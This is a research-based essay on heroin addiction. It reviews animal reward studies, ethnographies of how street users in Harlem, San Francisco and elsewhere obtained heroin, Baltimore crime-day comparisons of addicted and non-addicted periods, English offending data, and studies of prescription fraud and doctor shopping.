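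The third and boldest claim builds on an older idea that anything rewarding makes an animal move towards it, so that approach and reward are two expressions of one system. Wise and Bozarth compare the two to a bat's wing and a whale's flipper, which look different but have a common origin. If they are right, researchers could predict how addictive a drug will be by measuring how much it makes animals move.

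The best evidence concerns opioids, which look like the hardest case. Rats that had never been dependent quickly learned to press a lever for tiny injections of morphine into the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region where the dopamine cells lie. Morphine there also makes rats move about, and drugs that block dopamine stop this movement. Even after 72 hours of continuous morphine in that region, rats showed no withdrawal when given an opioid blocker. Morphine delivered to another region, the periaqueductal gray, did cause strong withdrawal, but rats would not learn to press a lever for it. So morphine can be rewarding without relieving withdrawal, and its rewarding and activating effects start in the same small area.

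This fits with relapses that happen long after withdrawal has passed. It is weaker evidence that activation and reward are the same, since one group of cells can have more than one effect. Wise and Bozarth themselves thought the evidence reasonably convincing only for amphetamine, cocaine and opioids, and they could not say whether barbiturates stimulated movement through dopamine. Caffeine also fits their theory poorly, because it clearly makes rodents more active but animals won't work very hard to get it.

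Later research has been mixed. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the activating effects of opioids and alcohol can grow with repeated use, as those of amphetamine do, though individuals differ greatly in susceptibility. This supports the claim that depressants have a stimulant side. But the review *Heroin and its metabolites* cites considerable evidence against using movement to measure how rewarding a drug is, though many laboratories still do. The theory is also harder to apply to everyday behaviour because most of the prisoners at Lexington moved about less after weeks on heroin.

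Sedating drugs probably do have activating effects, as the theory claims, but these effects are probably not the reliable index of addiction that it takes them to be. Activity of this kind is also very different from resourcefulness, since an animal can stay active without choosing its own route. Wise and Bozarth mention, for example, that a dog given amphetamine while following another dog may keep following it for hours.

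## The daily work of getting heroin

Someone who depends on heroin and has none left has to find more, usually that day. "Taking Care of Business" (1969), by the anthropologist Edward Preble and John Casey, describes how poor people in New York did this. Preble and Casey interviewed patients in the drug addiction unit of Manhattan State Hospital, and observed and talked to users in East Harlem, the Lower East Side, Yorkville and Claremont. About 85 percent of the unit's patients came from neighbourhoods like these, so Preble and Casey could observe, outside the hospital, the sort of people whom psychiatrists mostly met on a ward.

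Heroin reached these streets through a long chain of sellers. Importers sold it to wholesalers, who diluted it and sold smaller lots to other dealers, who diluted it again. The last seller was the "juggler", a user who sold small bags to other users to pay for his own. By then the heroin was weak and expensive. Preble and Casey argued that poor users therefore had to make getting it a full-time occupation.

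They also made the bolder claim that heroin gave these users a reason to pursue a meaningful, though deviant, life, with work to do and people to do it with. They did not think it gave them a blissful escape from the troubles of ghetto life. This was nearly the opposite of the retreatist theory, which had put drug addicts among the people who have given up.

Researchers can tell whether heroin users are busy by counting what they do, but they have more difficulty telling whether the work gives users a purpose. A man who has to raise money by noon will look purposeful whether or not he values the search for heroin.

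### Eleven thousand days in Harlem

Preble spent his last years on a project that measured this daily work. Its report, *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users* (Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues, 1983), describes what 201 people in East and Central Harlem did over a total of 11,417 person-days in the early 1980s. The team rented storefronts and hired former heroin users to recruit people from the street. Participants came in on five consecutive days to describe the day before, then once a week for four weeks to describe the previous seven days, which covered 33 days per person. Some returned months later for further rounds. The researchers typically paid $10 an interview and asked what people had stolen, earned, bought, used and received from others.

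Asking about the previous day or week brings out small transactions, such as getting half a bag from a friend, that people would forget a year later. The interviewers checked income against spending, and staff sometimes saw what participants had described. They saw one man who regularly reported stealing car parts walking down the street with a bumper on his shoulder. Such sightings are good evidence that people did the kinds of things they reported, though they cannot confirm the dollar amounts.

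The way participants were recruited limits what the study can show. The team tried to draw a random sample from blocks in East Harlem but had to give up. Field workers instead looked for people who injected drugs, spent most of their time on the street and routinely committed crimes, and they made a special effort to find robbers, burglars and thieves. They were unlikely to bring in a methadone patient with a job, or a heroin user who stayed at home. Because participants were selected for street life and crime, the study can't show that these are typical of heroin users, and Johnson and colleagues warn against generalising even to other opiate users in New York. Their figures are much better evidence of how people already living this way got their heroin.

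The researchers had meant to study "addicts", but they could not tell who was physically dependent, and many participants reported days without heroin. They therefore sorted people by how often they used it. The 62 "daily" users took heroin six or seven days a week and used about $40 worth, or four street bags, on each of those days. Many users claimed habits of $50 to $100 a day or more. The researchers suggest that these users may have been reporting how much they wanted to use, or forgetting the days when they had little or none.

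### Steering, touting and copping

Nearly all the participants worked in the drug trade in some way, but fewer than half sold drugs for cash during the days they described. About three-quarters earned drugs by steering, touting or copping, work that earlier researchers had largely overlooked.

A steerer directs a buyer to a dealer. A tout looks for customers for a particular dealer. A "cop man" takes the buyer's money to the dealer and brings back the drugs, so the buyer and dealer never meet. Someone might do all three in one sale, so the researchers counted the roles together.

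Blackie D., a 35-year-old man who used heroin daily, steered buyers mainly to one dealer. If he sent five people who each bought a "quarter", a packet worth $50, the dealer gave him one. Another daily user, Ephraim S., filled in when a dealer's regular steerer went to Puerto Rico for three weeks. On what he called a slow day, he waited in the street, took buyers' money up to the dealer's apartment and came back with their drugs. The dealer gave him $80 and $65 worth of heroin, and the buyers gave him $2 and a little heroin and cocaine.

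Direct selling also took several forms. Gaston I., aged 50, was a "juggler", who sold some of the heroin he bought and used the rest. One day in September 1981 he bought a quarter for $40, divided it into ten $10 bags, sold six and used four. The next day he sold only two and used eight. If he paid the same price both times, he used twelve bags over the two days at no net cost. China A., aged 29, spent a couple of weeks as a "house connection", selling from her apartment. Runners brought customers' money to a fortified door, knocked in code to show how many bags they wanted, and passed the cash through a peephole. She reported making 70 heroin sales and 200 to 300 cocaine sales on one day in July.

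People also did many smaller jobs. They rented out "works" (a needle and syringe), ran shooting galleries, where others paid for a place to inject, or injected customers who could not reach a vein themselves. They also worked for dealers, testing heroin to judge how far it could be diluted, carrying or holding stock, watching for police, or cooking and cleaning.

Some people did these jobs shrewdly. Neville E. held heroin for a dealer and counted the buyers' money. The dealer paid him $50 a day, and Neville also stole $20 to $50 of the takings and removed a little heroin from the bags before handing them over. Others were less competent. Tom S. could keep $4 of every $10 he took for a dealer, but the money was always wrong, which angered the dealer. Tom explained that he was injecting drugs all day.

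Across all participants, steering, touting and copping paid about 22 percent of the value of the drugs exchanged, and direct selling paid about a third. Daily users earned about $7 a transaction from steering and related jobs, mostly in drugs. A few of these jobs could therefore provide a day's heroin without the user having to steal or even handle much money. Johnson and colleagues suggest that many users preferred this work because more serious crimes carried such heavy penalties relative to what they paid.

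### A year's accounts

The researchers multiplied each person's average day by 365 to estimate a year at liberty. For daily users, the average criminal income, in dollars of the time, was as follows:

| Source | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Cash from theft, burglary, robbery, prostitution and other non-drug crime | $8,540 |
| Cash from selling drugs, steering and related work | $2,752 |
| Drugs as pay for steering, touting and copping | $2,949 |
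| Drugs as pay for selling | $548 |
| Stolen drugs | $519 |
| Drugs, alcohol and cigarettes from other people, free | $3,403 |
| **Total** | **$18,711** |

The first two rows total $11,292 in cash from crime. Daily users consumed drugs worth $17,283 a year, including $13,189 worth of heroin, roughly $2,500 worth of cocaine and $741 worth of alcohol.

They needed less than $17,283 in cash to do this. They spent $7,601 on heroin, 58 percent of the value of the heroin they used. They probably paid even less for their own use, since jugglers like Gaston bought heroin partly to sell it. Using the retail value of what users inject to estimate how much they steal would therefore give far too high a figure.

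Kitty D., a 24-year-old woman who sold sex, used heroin every day. In one week of January 1982 she used $240 worth and paid $120. Friends gave her $100 worth, and she got the other $20 worth by "copping short", or persuading a seller to take less than the usual price. She bought no heroin on two of the seven days.

Someone who accepted a gift from a friend's bag was expected to share his own later. This was sensible insurance for people whose income varied so much, and it counts as planning ahead even if nobody thought of it that way. But gifts cannot supply a whole neighbourhood, because someone has to buy, earn or steal every bag before anyone can share it.

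Theft still mattered a great deal. Among daily users, a burglary brought in about $86 on average, enough for roughly two days' heroin, and shoplifting for resale brought in about $32. But these users committed non-drug crimes on only about a third of days. They earned cash or drugs in the drug trade, or were given drugs, drink or cigarettes, on 82 percent of days.

The 201 participants spent about $1,000 a year on food and $700 on shelter, and these amounts did not vary much with how often they used heroin. The food money, less than $3 a day, mostly went on snacks, because people ate their proper meals with relatives or girlfriends. Very few rented their own apartments, and most stayed with someone who paid the rent. In return, they gave a little cash or bought a few groceries. Family and friends provided meals, shelter and other goods worth about $1,400 a year. Participants' cash from jobs,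 welfare, relatives and other non-criminal sources came to slightly over $4,000 a year, which was below the federal poverty line of $4,729 for a single person.

These accounts measure dollars and transactions rather than hours, which limits what they can show about passivity. Daily users took part in about 880 drug sales and errands a year, or between two and three a day, and some of these may have taken only minutes. Participants spent most of the daytime on the street or in places such as shooting galleries, and often stayed out late into the night, but some of that time must have been spent waiting or injecting. The figures show that these people did not lie around until heroin arrived, but not that they were busy from morning to night.

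The dollar values are also somewhat artificial. The researchers valued free and stolen drugs at the street price, but a man who accepts a $10 bag from a friend might not have paid $10 for it. They calculated the yearly totals as if a person spent the whole year out of custody, although most participants had been in jail or prison at some point.

### Beyond Harlem

In the Heroin Lifestyle Study, former heroin addicts interviewed 124 Black men in Chicago, New York, Washington and Philadelphia (Hanson, Beschner and colleagues, 1985). According to Walters in *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, these men used heroin daily and spent most of their time getting money and making connections. They hustled, begged, borrowed, stole, sold drugs and took whatever legal jobs came up. About 45 percent also used other drugs, including alcohol and marijuana, on a typical day.

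Walters adds that the men's lives were in some ways ordinary, and sometimes not very different from those of people who did not use heroin. The Harlem accounts fit this description better than one of constant adventure. A man who borrows $5 from his sister and spends the afternoon unloading a truck is working for his heroin, but he is not doing anything very daring. However, the interviews cover only men, and a man asked about a typical day may leave out the days when he found nothing and stayed in bed.

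Other researchers saw poverty as central to this life. In her New York ethnography, Alisse Waterston portrayed street addicts as members of the city's working poor, many of whom had been displaced by gentrification. Earnings in Harlem support her comparison. Participants made an average of $16 a day from non-drug crime, and those who ran errands for dealers were paid in drugs, which left them no savings. The work that Preble and Casey called a career offered low pay, no security and little prospect of promotion.

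Philippe Bourgois and Jeff Schonberg spent about twelve years among homeless people who injected heroin in San Francisco, and described them in *Righteous Dopefiend* (2009). In one scene, two "running partners", Frank and Felix, prepare a quarter-gram bag of heroin under a freeway on a sheet of plywood laid over a milk crate, surrounded by human faeces and empty wine bottles. Running partners pool what they have, and the wider group shares heroin with people who are ill from withdrawal and expects the same in return. This is much like the informal insurance in Harlem, though here people had even less to fall back on. Someone who looked only at the camp could easily miss how much work it took to keep both men supplied.

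Women's accounts give a further reason to doubt that the hustle is a satisfying career. In her dissertation on women and heroin, Rosenbaum (1979) treated relationships and motherhood as difficulties in "taking care of business". She found that heroin often seemed at first to widen a woman's choices but soon narrowed them, because she had to find illegal work and her health suffered. A mother also has to look after her children while she raises money, and they may need her when she has to meet a seller. Kitty and China were active and capable, but it is hard to tell from a week of transactions whether either wanted to live like this.

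All these researchers tended to meet people who were on the street or in contact with others who were. They might see little of a woman whose partner buys heroin for both of them, or a man who can afford to have it delivered to his home. They can also overlook someone who was busy getting heroin last month and is now too ill to go out. This kind of fieldwork is therefore better at showing that resourceful heroin users exist than at showing how common they are.

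Fentanyl may have changed the daily routine since these studies. Its effect is shorter than heroin's, so people have less time between doses to raise money. But where a dose costs less than heroin did, they also need to raise less for each one. The long-acting sedatives in Philadelphia's supply could also cut into working hours. Even a resourceful person who loses several hours to medetomidine after each dose would struggle to keep up Ephraim's job.

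### Is the hustle a means or an end?

Preble and Casey's explanation suggests that the work is a means of getting heroin. If users have to work all day because heroin is weak and expensive, they should work less when it is cheap or when they want less of it. The Harlem figures broadly fit this. People who used heroin on about two days a week or fewer made $4,451 a year in cash from crime, those who used it on three to five days made $7,121, and daily users made $11,292. Daily users stole on more days, but they did not commit more thefts or make more money than the others on the days they stole. They also spent no more than the others on food, rent and other ordinary expenses, so the extra money evidently went on drugs.

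Johnson and colleagues also note that criminal income was about equal to the value of the drugs people used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because drugs received as pay or gifts count toward both totals. The cash comparison avoids this problem, but people who are better at stealing may use more heroin because they can afford it. In that case, the money would still be a means to heroin, but they would not be working harder because of a greater need for it.

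Barry O., aged 37, used heroin on some days and not others, and committed no non-drug crimes except dodging subway fares. He said he avoided crime because he was trying to cut down on drugs. If he had enjoyed crime for its own sake, cutting down on drugs would have given him no reason to avoid it.

The best Harlem counterexample is Ben Q., a 41-year-old who used heroin daily. He and a partner burgled a drug dealer's apartment, and Ben's share was $8,235, nearly three-quarters of what an average daily user made from crime in a year. He gave his wife $4,000 and talked of taking a computer course or putting money down on a house, but did neither. The next day he was back on the street selling single marijuana cigarettes. When the interviewer asked why, he said he liked to hang out and didn't like being bored.

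Ben clearly did not need the money that day. But he was describing the pleasure of being on the street with people he knew, and selling marijuana was something he did while he was there. His account of one unusual day is only one man's, but it is some evidence that people value the company and the activity, and weaker evidence that they value the search for heroin.

According to Recovery Stories' *Stopping Heroin Use Without Treatment*, former users had to fill the time that drug use and related activities had taken up. Some had spent whole days shoplifting, selling the goods, buying heroin and using it. Former users turned to work, child-care, religion, politics or exercise, which sometimes became almost the only thing in their lives. This suggests that the hustle had organised their days. But a person can miss the routine of a job he took only for the wages, so it does not follow that they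 had used heroin for the sake of the hustle.

*Heroin Use as an Attempt To Cope* (1974), a clinical paper based on five cases, offers a less flattering explanation of the same facts. It argues that people turn to opiates because they have found no other way of dealing with stress, and that the addict's "pseudoculture" fills a social vacuum and takes the place of real attachments. On this account, the street gives users something to belong to, but only because they lack anything better. Five patients are too few to establish this, and people in a psychiatrist's care may be lonelier than other users. The word "pseudoculture" also assumes that friendships between heroin users are not genuine, which is hard to reconcile with the $100 worth of heroin that Kitty's friends gave her in a week when she could pay for only half of what she used.

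Most of the evidence suggests that the hustle begins as a way to get heroin, and that for some people it also becomes a large part of their life's purpose. Its importance probably depends on what else they have in their lives. Former users who had kept strong relationships outside the drug world found it fairly easy to fill their time, while those who had lived almost entirely among other users, often since they were young, found it much harder.

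## Counting days of crime in and out of addiction

The Harlem researchers compared people who used heroin every day with people who used it less often, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the difference in crime. Researchers in Baltimore instead compared periods when men were addicted to opiates with periods when the same men were not. If the hustle is mainly a way of getting heroin, most of it should stop when a man stops using heroin regularly.

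### The crime-day

Counting offences gives misleading averages. China A., the Harlem dealer, reported at least 270 sales in one day. Someone who shoplifted once a day would take about nine months to commit as many offences. A few people like China A. can raise a group's average so much that it describes hardly anyone in the group.

The sociologist John Ball got round this by counting crime-days when he analysed the life histories of men in Baltimore. He and his colleagues described the measure in the National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Problems of Drug Dependence, 1979* (1979). A crime-day is a 24-hour period in which a person commits one or more crimes. China's busy day would count as one, and so would a day on which someone stole a single coat. Using or possessing drugs does not count as a crime here, so nobody accumulates crime-days just by being addicted.

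The researchers then accounted for time at risk, the time between the start of a man's addiction and his interview, excluding any time in prison or jail. A man's crime-days per year at risk can range from 0 to 365, however many offences he commits in a day.

Ball, Shaffer and Nurco (1983) later divided crime-days into five types in *The Day-to-Day Criminality of Heroin Addicts in Baltimore*: theft, violence, drug dealing, confidence games and other crimes. A composite crime-day is a day with at least one crime of any type, and a multiple crime-day is a day with crimes of two or more types. Suppose a man steals a radio and sells heroin on Monday, makes ten heroin sales on Tuesday and commits no crime on Wednesday. He has one theft crime-day and two dealing crime-days, but only two composite crime-days, because Monday counts once. Only Monday is a multiple crime-day, because all ten of Tuesday's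 crimes were of the same type.

The measure counts a robbery and an illegal bet equally, and it doesn't show how much a person did in a day. It also leaves out legal work, so a day without crime is not necessarily idle.

### The same men on and off heroin

The Baltimore team began with 243 men, chosen at random from 4,069 people whom the city's police had listed as known addicts between 1952 and 1971. In interviews lasting about three hours, the men described their drug use, work and crime since they had first become addicted. They averaged 248 crime-days a year when they were addicted and 41 when they were not. These averages leave out six men who reported no crime; including them would lower the figures to about 242 and 40.

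The men differed greatly in how often they committed crimes. The 41 whose usual crime was daily theft had 348 crime-days a year when addicted and 110 when not. Another 57, who stole only now and then, had 141 crime-days a year when addicted and 7 when not. The researchers sorted the men into nine types of criminal career, and men of every type committed much less crime when not addicted, so a few extreme cases cannot explain the overall result.

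The team later added 111 men whom the police had identified more recently, making 354, so their results extend the earlier study and are not an independent replication. In *Trends in the Commission of Crime Among Narcotic Addicts*, Nurco, Shaffer and colleagues (1983) counted a man as addicted if he had used narcotics on at least four days a week for at least a month. Off periods could include occasional opiate use and frequent use of other drugs, so the difference in crime between addiction and complete abstinence might well have been larger.

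The first addiction period lasted 815 days on average, and the 354 men committed crimes on 69.8 percent of those days. The first off period lasted 887 days, and they committed crimes on 22.4 percent of those days. Multiplying by 365 gives 255 crime-days a year in the first addiction period and 82 in the first off period.

This is a threefold difference, whereas the difference for the 243 men was sixfold. Much of the discrepancy is because the earlier average of 41 covered all off periods, while the 82 covers only the first. The rate fell to 45 crime-days a year in the second off period, 44 in the third and 14 in the fourth. Across all periods, the 354 men averaged 255 crime-days a year when addicted and 65 when not.

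That leaves the gap between 65 and 41, which could come from the 111 additional men or from changes the researchers made when they recoded the interviews to separate the five types of crime. If the recoding had made no difference, the totals for the two groups suggest that the additional men would have committed crimes on about half of their days off opiates. That seems very high, so recoding probably explains some of the gap.

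The fall across successive off periods could also be misleading, because fewer men contribute to each later figure, and only 32 had a fourth off period. Nurco and colleagues therefore followed the same men across periods. The 78 men with at least three off periods averaged 110 crime-days a year in the first, 87 in the second and 62 in the third. The 153 men with at least four addiction periods averaged 234, 259, 280 and 255 in the first four, with no steady rise or fall. So crime tended to return to about its old level when these men resumed regular use, even though it fell from one off period to the next.

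In their text, Ball and colleagues give a mean of 2,119 crime-days per man over about nine years at risk. The mean should be 2,189, which is the figure in their table and the result of dividing their total of 774,777 crime-days by 354 men. This measure counts a day with both theft and dealing twice. Measured in composite crime-days, which count each day only once, each man committed crimes on about 1,700 separate days on average.

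### Theft, confidence games and arrest

The following table converts the percentages for each type of crime into days per year:

| Type of crime | First addiction period | First off period |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 125 | 34 |
| Other crimes | 101 | 30 |
| Drug dealing | 84 | 23 |
| Confidence games | 27 | 2 |
| Violence | 8 | 0.5 |
| **Any crime** | **255** | **82** |

The rows add up to more than the total because people committed more than one type of crime on some days. "Other crimes" were mainly illegal gambling, pimping and selling stolen goods, according to Shaffer, Nurco and colleagues, in *The Frequency of Nonnarcotic Drug Use and Its Relationship to Criminal Activity*. Confidence games included forging cheques and drug prescriptions.

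Theft was the most common type of crime in both the first addiction period and the first off period. Confidence offences were 14 times as frequent in the addiction period as in the off period, while theft, dealing and other crimes were three to four times as frequent. The ratio for confidence offences is so high partly because the men hardly ever committed them when they were off opiates. Theft increased far more in absolute terms, but confidence offences are better evidence of resourcefulness than most thefts because the offender has to invent a story or fake a document and get someone to believe it.

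The men also combined different kinds of crime more often when they were addicted. About a third of their composite crime-days in addiction periods were multiple crime-days, compared with 8 percent in off periods. They seem to have been taking opportunities as they arose more than repeating one routine, though the figures do not show whether anyone planned the combinations.

The police arrested men in the original sample 2,869 times over about eleven years, or roughly once for every 165 crime-days. The men who committed crimes most often had fewer arrests per crime-day. They may have been more skilful, but they may also have committed more of the offences that police seldom act on. The chance of arrest varied by type of crime and was higher for violent crimes. A researcher who relied on arrest records would miss nearly all of these men's crimes and would have trouble identifying the most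 active offenders.

### New York and Philadelphia

The Baltimore rates may be unusually high because the sample came from a police list. As a partial check, Ball (1991), in *Similarity of Crime Rates Among Male Heroin Addicts*, asked 617 patients of six methadone programmes about their lives before treatment. When addicted and at large, they averaged 217 crime-days a year in New York, 269 in Philadelphia and 227 in Baltimore. They committed between 567 and 631 offences a year, or two to three per crime-day.

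These rates are close to the earlier ones, although the men came from clinics. Clinic patients are not typical either, since people often seek treatment when their lives are going especially badly. Like street fieldwork, recruiting from clinics or police lists would miss a man who quietly paid for his heroin from his wages. Because so few crime-days led to arrest, even a regular thief might stay off a police list for a long time.

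In *Comparison by Race/Ethnicity of Narcotic Addict Crime Rates*, Nurco, Ball and colleagues used interviews from 1983 and 1984 to compare men's crime during their longest addiction period and their first off period in the same three cities. The amount and type of crime depended somewhat on the city and the men's race or ethnicity, but more on whether they were addicted at the time.

Selection is a smaller problem when comparing a man's addicted periods with his non-addicted ones than when estimating overall crime rates. A sample of unusually criminal men could still show correctly that those men commit more crime when addicted, but not how large the change would be in someone who had never been in trouble. Few men dropped out of the Baltimore sample. The researchers located 98 percent of them and interviewed 92 percent of those who were alive and not in mental institutions.

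### Can men remember years of crime?

Bonito, Nurco and Shaffer (1976) compared what the Baltimore men said with official records. According to Ball and colleagues' summary of the study, the men's accounts were more accurate and candid than police and juvenile files on some points. The men often got the year of their first arrest or conviction wrong, usually by one year, but there was no evidence that they deliberately hid or exaggerated their crimes.

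This suggests the men were honest, but it cannot confirm the number of crime-days. Researchers can check a man's account of an arrest against a file, whereas more than 99 percent of crime-days led to no arrest. The men also reported many crimes as weekly rates, which the researchers converted into crime-days by fixed rules. A man who says he stole five times a week for two years is describing a typical week as he remembers it, and may well have forgotten the weeks when he was ill or found nothing to steal.

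Memory could also exaggerate the contrast. The interviewers asked about crime separately for each addiction and off period, so a man who believed that heroin had made him a thief might remember the addiction periods as more criminal than they were. The Harlem interviews, which relied much less on memory, give the Baltimore figures some support. The Baltimore men reported theft on 34 percent of days in their first addiction period, close to the share of days on which Harlem's daily users committed non-drug crimes. The Baltimore rates are probably somewhat too high, but faulty memory seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

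### Does heroin cause the crime?

Ball, Rosen and colleagues (1981), in *Criminality of Heroin Addicts*, concluded that opiate use itself was the main cause of the men's high crime rates. In 1983 Ball and colleagues said more cautiously that heroin addiction causes crime in the way that smoking causes cancer, making it more likely without being its only cause. Shaffer and colleagues add that some men commit a great deal of crime whether or not they are addicted, and that many began before they used narcotics.

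The best argument that addiction increases crime comes from comparing each man with himself at different times. A violent childhood, a poor education or a reckless temperament might lead someone both to steal and to use heroin. But a man's childhood doesn't change, so it cannot explain why he steals on more days during periods of addiction. Growing older cannot easily explain the pattern either, because crime rose again when the men returned to regular use.

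The comparison is weaker at ruling out causes that change over time. A man who finds a steady job or a new partner may give up both heroin and theft. One who has just left prison may avoid both because he is afraid of going back. A man might even stop stealing first and then stop using heroin because he can no longer pay for it.

Other drugs are another possible explanation. Shaffer and colleagues found that the men used more cocaine and barbiturates during addiction periods. Among Black men in those periods, heavier cocaine users tended to have more crime-days (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match), so cocaine might account for part of the rise in their crime. Among white men, cocaine use and crime were not significantly related, so cocaine is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

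Another objection is that many people who become addicted were already committing crimes. *Pathways through opiate use and offending* (Hayhurst, Pierce and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 20 American and British studies that combined official crime records with information from before and after people started using opiates. On average, recorded offending began at age 16.7 and opiate use at 19.6. The real gap may well be longer, because people usually commit their first crime some time before their first arrest.

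Heroin did not turn people into criminals if they were already offending before they used it, but it may have made them offend more. In 14 of the 15 independent samples for which Hayhurst and colleagues had usable rates, recorded offending was higher after opiate use began. But most people commit more crime as they go through adolescence anyway, and none of the studies had a comparison group that adequately controlled for this.

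In a more recent English study, *Insights into the link between drug use and criminality*, Pierce, Hayhurst and colleagues (2017) traced the criminal records of people aged 18 to 39 whom the police had arrested and tested for drugs between 2005 and 2009. The records went back to age 10. The study compared 18,965 people who tested positive for opiates with 78,838 who tested negative for both opiates and cocaine. About two-thirds of the opiate users had treatment records that gave the age they started using.

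Men's recorded offences rose from 1.20 a year before they started using opiates to 2.77 a year afterwards, but the increase relative to the comparison group was much smaller. After allowing for age and year of birth, the men offended at twice the comparison group's rate before they started and at 2.32 times that rate afterwards, a 16 percent increase in the ratio.

The change was much larger for women. Their ratio doubled, from 2.80 to 5.61, and their recorded offences rose from 0.46 to 2.69 a year, almost the same as the men's. The Baltimore samples contained no women, so those studies could not have detected this.

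Differences in method may explain why the 16 percent difference in England is so much smaller than the fourfold difference in Baltimore. Pierce and colleagues compared the years before a person's first opiate use with all the years after it, including any periods when the person had stopped. If a man used heroin for two years and then gave it up for five, all seven years would count as "after." The English study also counted only offences that ended in a conviction or an official caution, reprimand or warning. If frequent offenders are less likely to be caught for each crime, as in Baltimore, such records understate how much more crime they commit. Pierce and colleagues also mention that intoxicated users may be easier to catch, which would bias the result in the other direction.

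After men started using opiates, their ratio for minor money-making offences, such as shoplifting, fraud and drug supply, rose by 72 percent, and women's more than doubled. The ratio for violence fell among men and hardly changed among women. A need for money fits this pattern much better than the idea that opiates make people aggressive.

The Baltimore findings seem to contradict this, since the men's violence was 18 times as frequent in the first addiction period as in the first off period. But the Baltimore researchers counted robbery as violence, while the English researchers counted it as a serious money-making offence, so some of the increase may have been robbery for money.

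Based on these studies, heroin addiction probably increases crime substantially among people who, in many cases, would have committed some crime anyway. The Baltimore men had 255 crime-days a year when addicted and 65 in their off periods. If they would otherwise have offended at the off-period rate, addiction accounts for about three-quarters of their crime-days while addicted. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the changes that led men to stop using heroin would also have reduced their crime. For English men, the effect on recorded crime seems much smaller, and "main cause" overstates it.

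### Where heroin is cheap or prescribed

The Baltimore men had to buy an expensive drug from criminals. When they stopped using it regularly, they no longer needed as much money, but they probably also saw less of dealers and other users who could draw them into crime. Comparing addiction periods with off periods cannot separate these effects. A more informative study would keep people using heroin while changing what they pay for it.

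The evidence on price is limited. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an American study that found the link between opiate use and arrest had grown stronger over time. The researchers attributed this to higher heroin prices and tougher law enforcement. Higher prices give users a reason to steal more, whereas tougher enforcement can produce more arrests without any increase in theft. Since both changed at about the same time, the trend provides little evidence about the effect of price alone.

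The review also includes British research from a time when doctors could prescribe heroin. In a group of 236 patients at hospital clinics, convictions rose from 0.08 a year before opiate use to between 0.38 and 0.50 afterwards, depending on how they were calculated. Some patients may have had no prescription for part of that time, or one too small to replace what they bought, so the rise does not show that a legal supply fails to prevent crime. The patients were also getting older, and there was no comparison group to show how much their convictions would have risen without opiates.

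O'Donnell's survey of men with a legal supply in Kentucky points the other way, though it cannot show that the supply itself made the difference. The types of crime that rose in England also suggest that cheaper heroin would reduce theft, but it is less clear by how much. Hayhurst and colleagues cite other research in which money-making crime was more closely associated with people's behaviour and background than with how much they spent on drugs.

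Cheap or free heroin would also give people little reason to stop committing crimes that had nothing to do with paying for it. The English men had more than one recorded offence a year before they tried opiates. The Baltimore men committed crimes on 65 days a year when they were not addicted. Some of those crimes may have paid for occasional heroin or other drugs, but probably not all of them did.

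## Deception, concealment and prescription fraud

Confidence offences, which rose steeply when the Baltimore men were addicted, are one form of the dishonesty people associate with addiction. Someone who depends on a drug may deceive others to obtain it, conceal the use to avoid punishment or shame, or deceive himself about how serious the problem is. He may say something false in all three cases, but they take very different amounts of planning.

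A patient who finishes his painkillers early and tells his surgeon that somebody stole them is deceiving her to get more. In *Attitudes and Practices Surrounding Opioid Prescriptions following Open Reduction Internal Fixation*, a survey of Canadian orthopaedic surgeons, 61 percent said they had encountered prescription fraud. The kinds they named most often were unsupported claims of lost or stolen prescriptions, exaggerated pain and forgery. The survey recorded surgeons' suspicions and did not measure what share of patients did any of this. A patient who invents a theft has to work out what the surgeon will believe and what would make her refuse. That is good evidence of planning, although a story that has worked several times may need little thought.

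Hiding daily injections from a spouse for years takes a great deal of planning, but people can also conceal drug use simply by ticking "no" on a form. For *Feasibility of using breath sampling of non-volatiles*, researchers asked people on a night out whether they had used illicit drugs in the past 48 hours. Only 4.3 percent said yes, but 13 percent tested positive.

*Evaluation of self-deception* describes self-deception as a process that creates and sustains a belief contrary to the evidence a person has. *Neuroadaptive Changes Associated with Smoking* mentions a study of heavy drinkers, few of whom saw their drinking as a problem even when confronted with its consequences. Such a drinker may sincerely tell his doctor that all is well. Self-deception is not evidence of planning, since a man who set out to fool himself would know what he was doing. According to *Sex differences in cue-evoked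 drug-seeking tendencies*, poor insight is associated with stronger drug-seeking and worse treatment results, but this doesn't show which causes which.

### How common is doctor shopping?

"Doctor shopping" means obtaining overlapping prescriptions from several prescribers, typically without telling them about one another. Pharmacy records don't show what patients told their prescribers, so researchers have to infer deception from the number of prescribers.

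McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, used records of 146 million opioid prescriptions dispensed in the United States in 2008. For patients who had bought opioids in the first two months, an estimated 19 million nationally, they counted how many prescribers each used in the other ten months. If these patients had all belonged to one population, about 19,000 would have been expected to use more than five prescribers, but 359,000 did. A model with three populations fitted much better. Most patients averaged less than one further prescriber, a second group averaged two or three, and a small third group averaged ten.

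McDonald and Carlson presumed that the third group, about 135,000 people or 0.7 percent of the patients, were doctor shoppers. They bought an average of 32 opioid prescriptions each that year, accounting for 1.9 percent of all opioid prescriptions and 4 percent of the total by weight. These figures are approximate upper limits, partly because a family doctor's referral to a specialist adds a prescriber even when the patient isn't doctor shopping.

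The model also leaves individual cases uncertain. Among insured women born in 1972 who had used exactly seven prescribers, it placed 47 percent in the extreme group. A doctor who accused one of these women of doctor shopping would have been slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even if everyone in the extreme group was a doctor shopper.

Other researchers choose a threshold in advance. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*, did so with records from 562 general practices in the Australian state of Victoria. McDonald and Carlson summarise the other thresholds in this table:

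| Definition | Place and period | Share of patients | Share of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme group in the three-population model | United States, 2008 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| At least 3 prescribers and 3 pharmacies in a year | Massachusetts, 2006 | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| At least 5 prescribers and 5 pharmacies in a year | Massachusetts, 2006 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| At least 2 prescribers and 2 pharmacies within 30 days | California, 2007 | – | 12.8% |
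| At least 4 prescribers within 90 days | Victoria, 2017–2023 | 2.3% | – |

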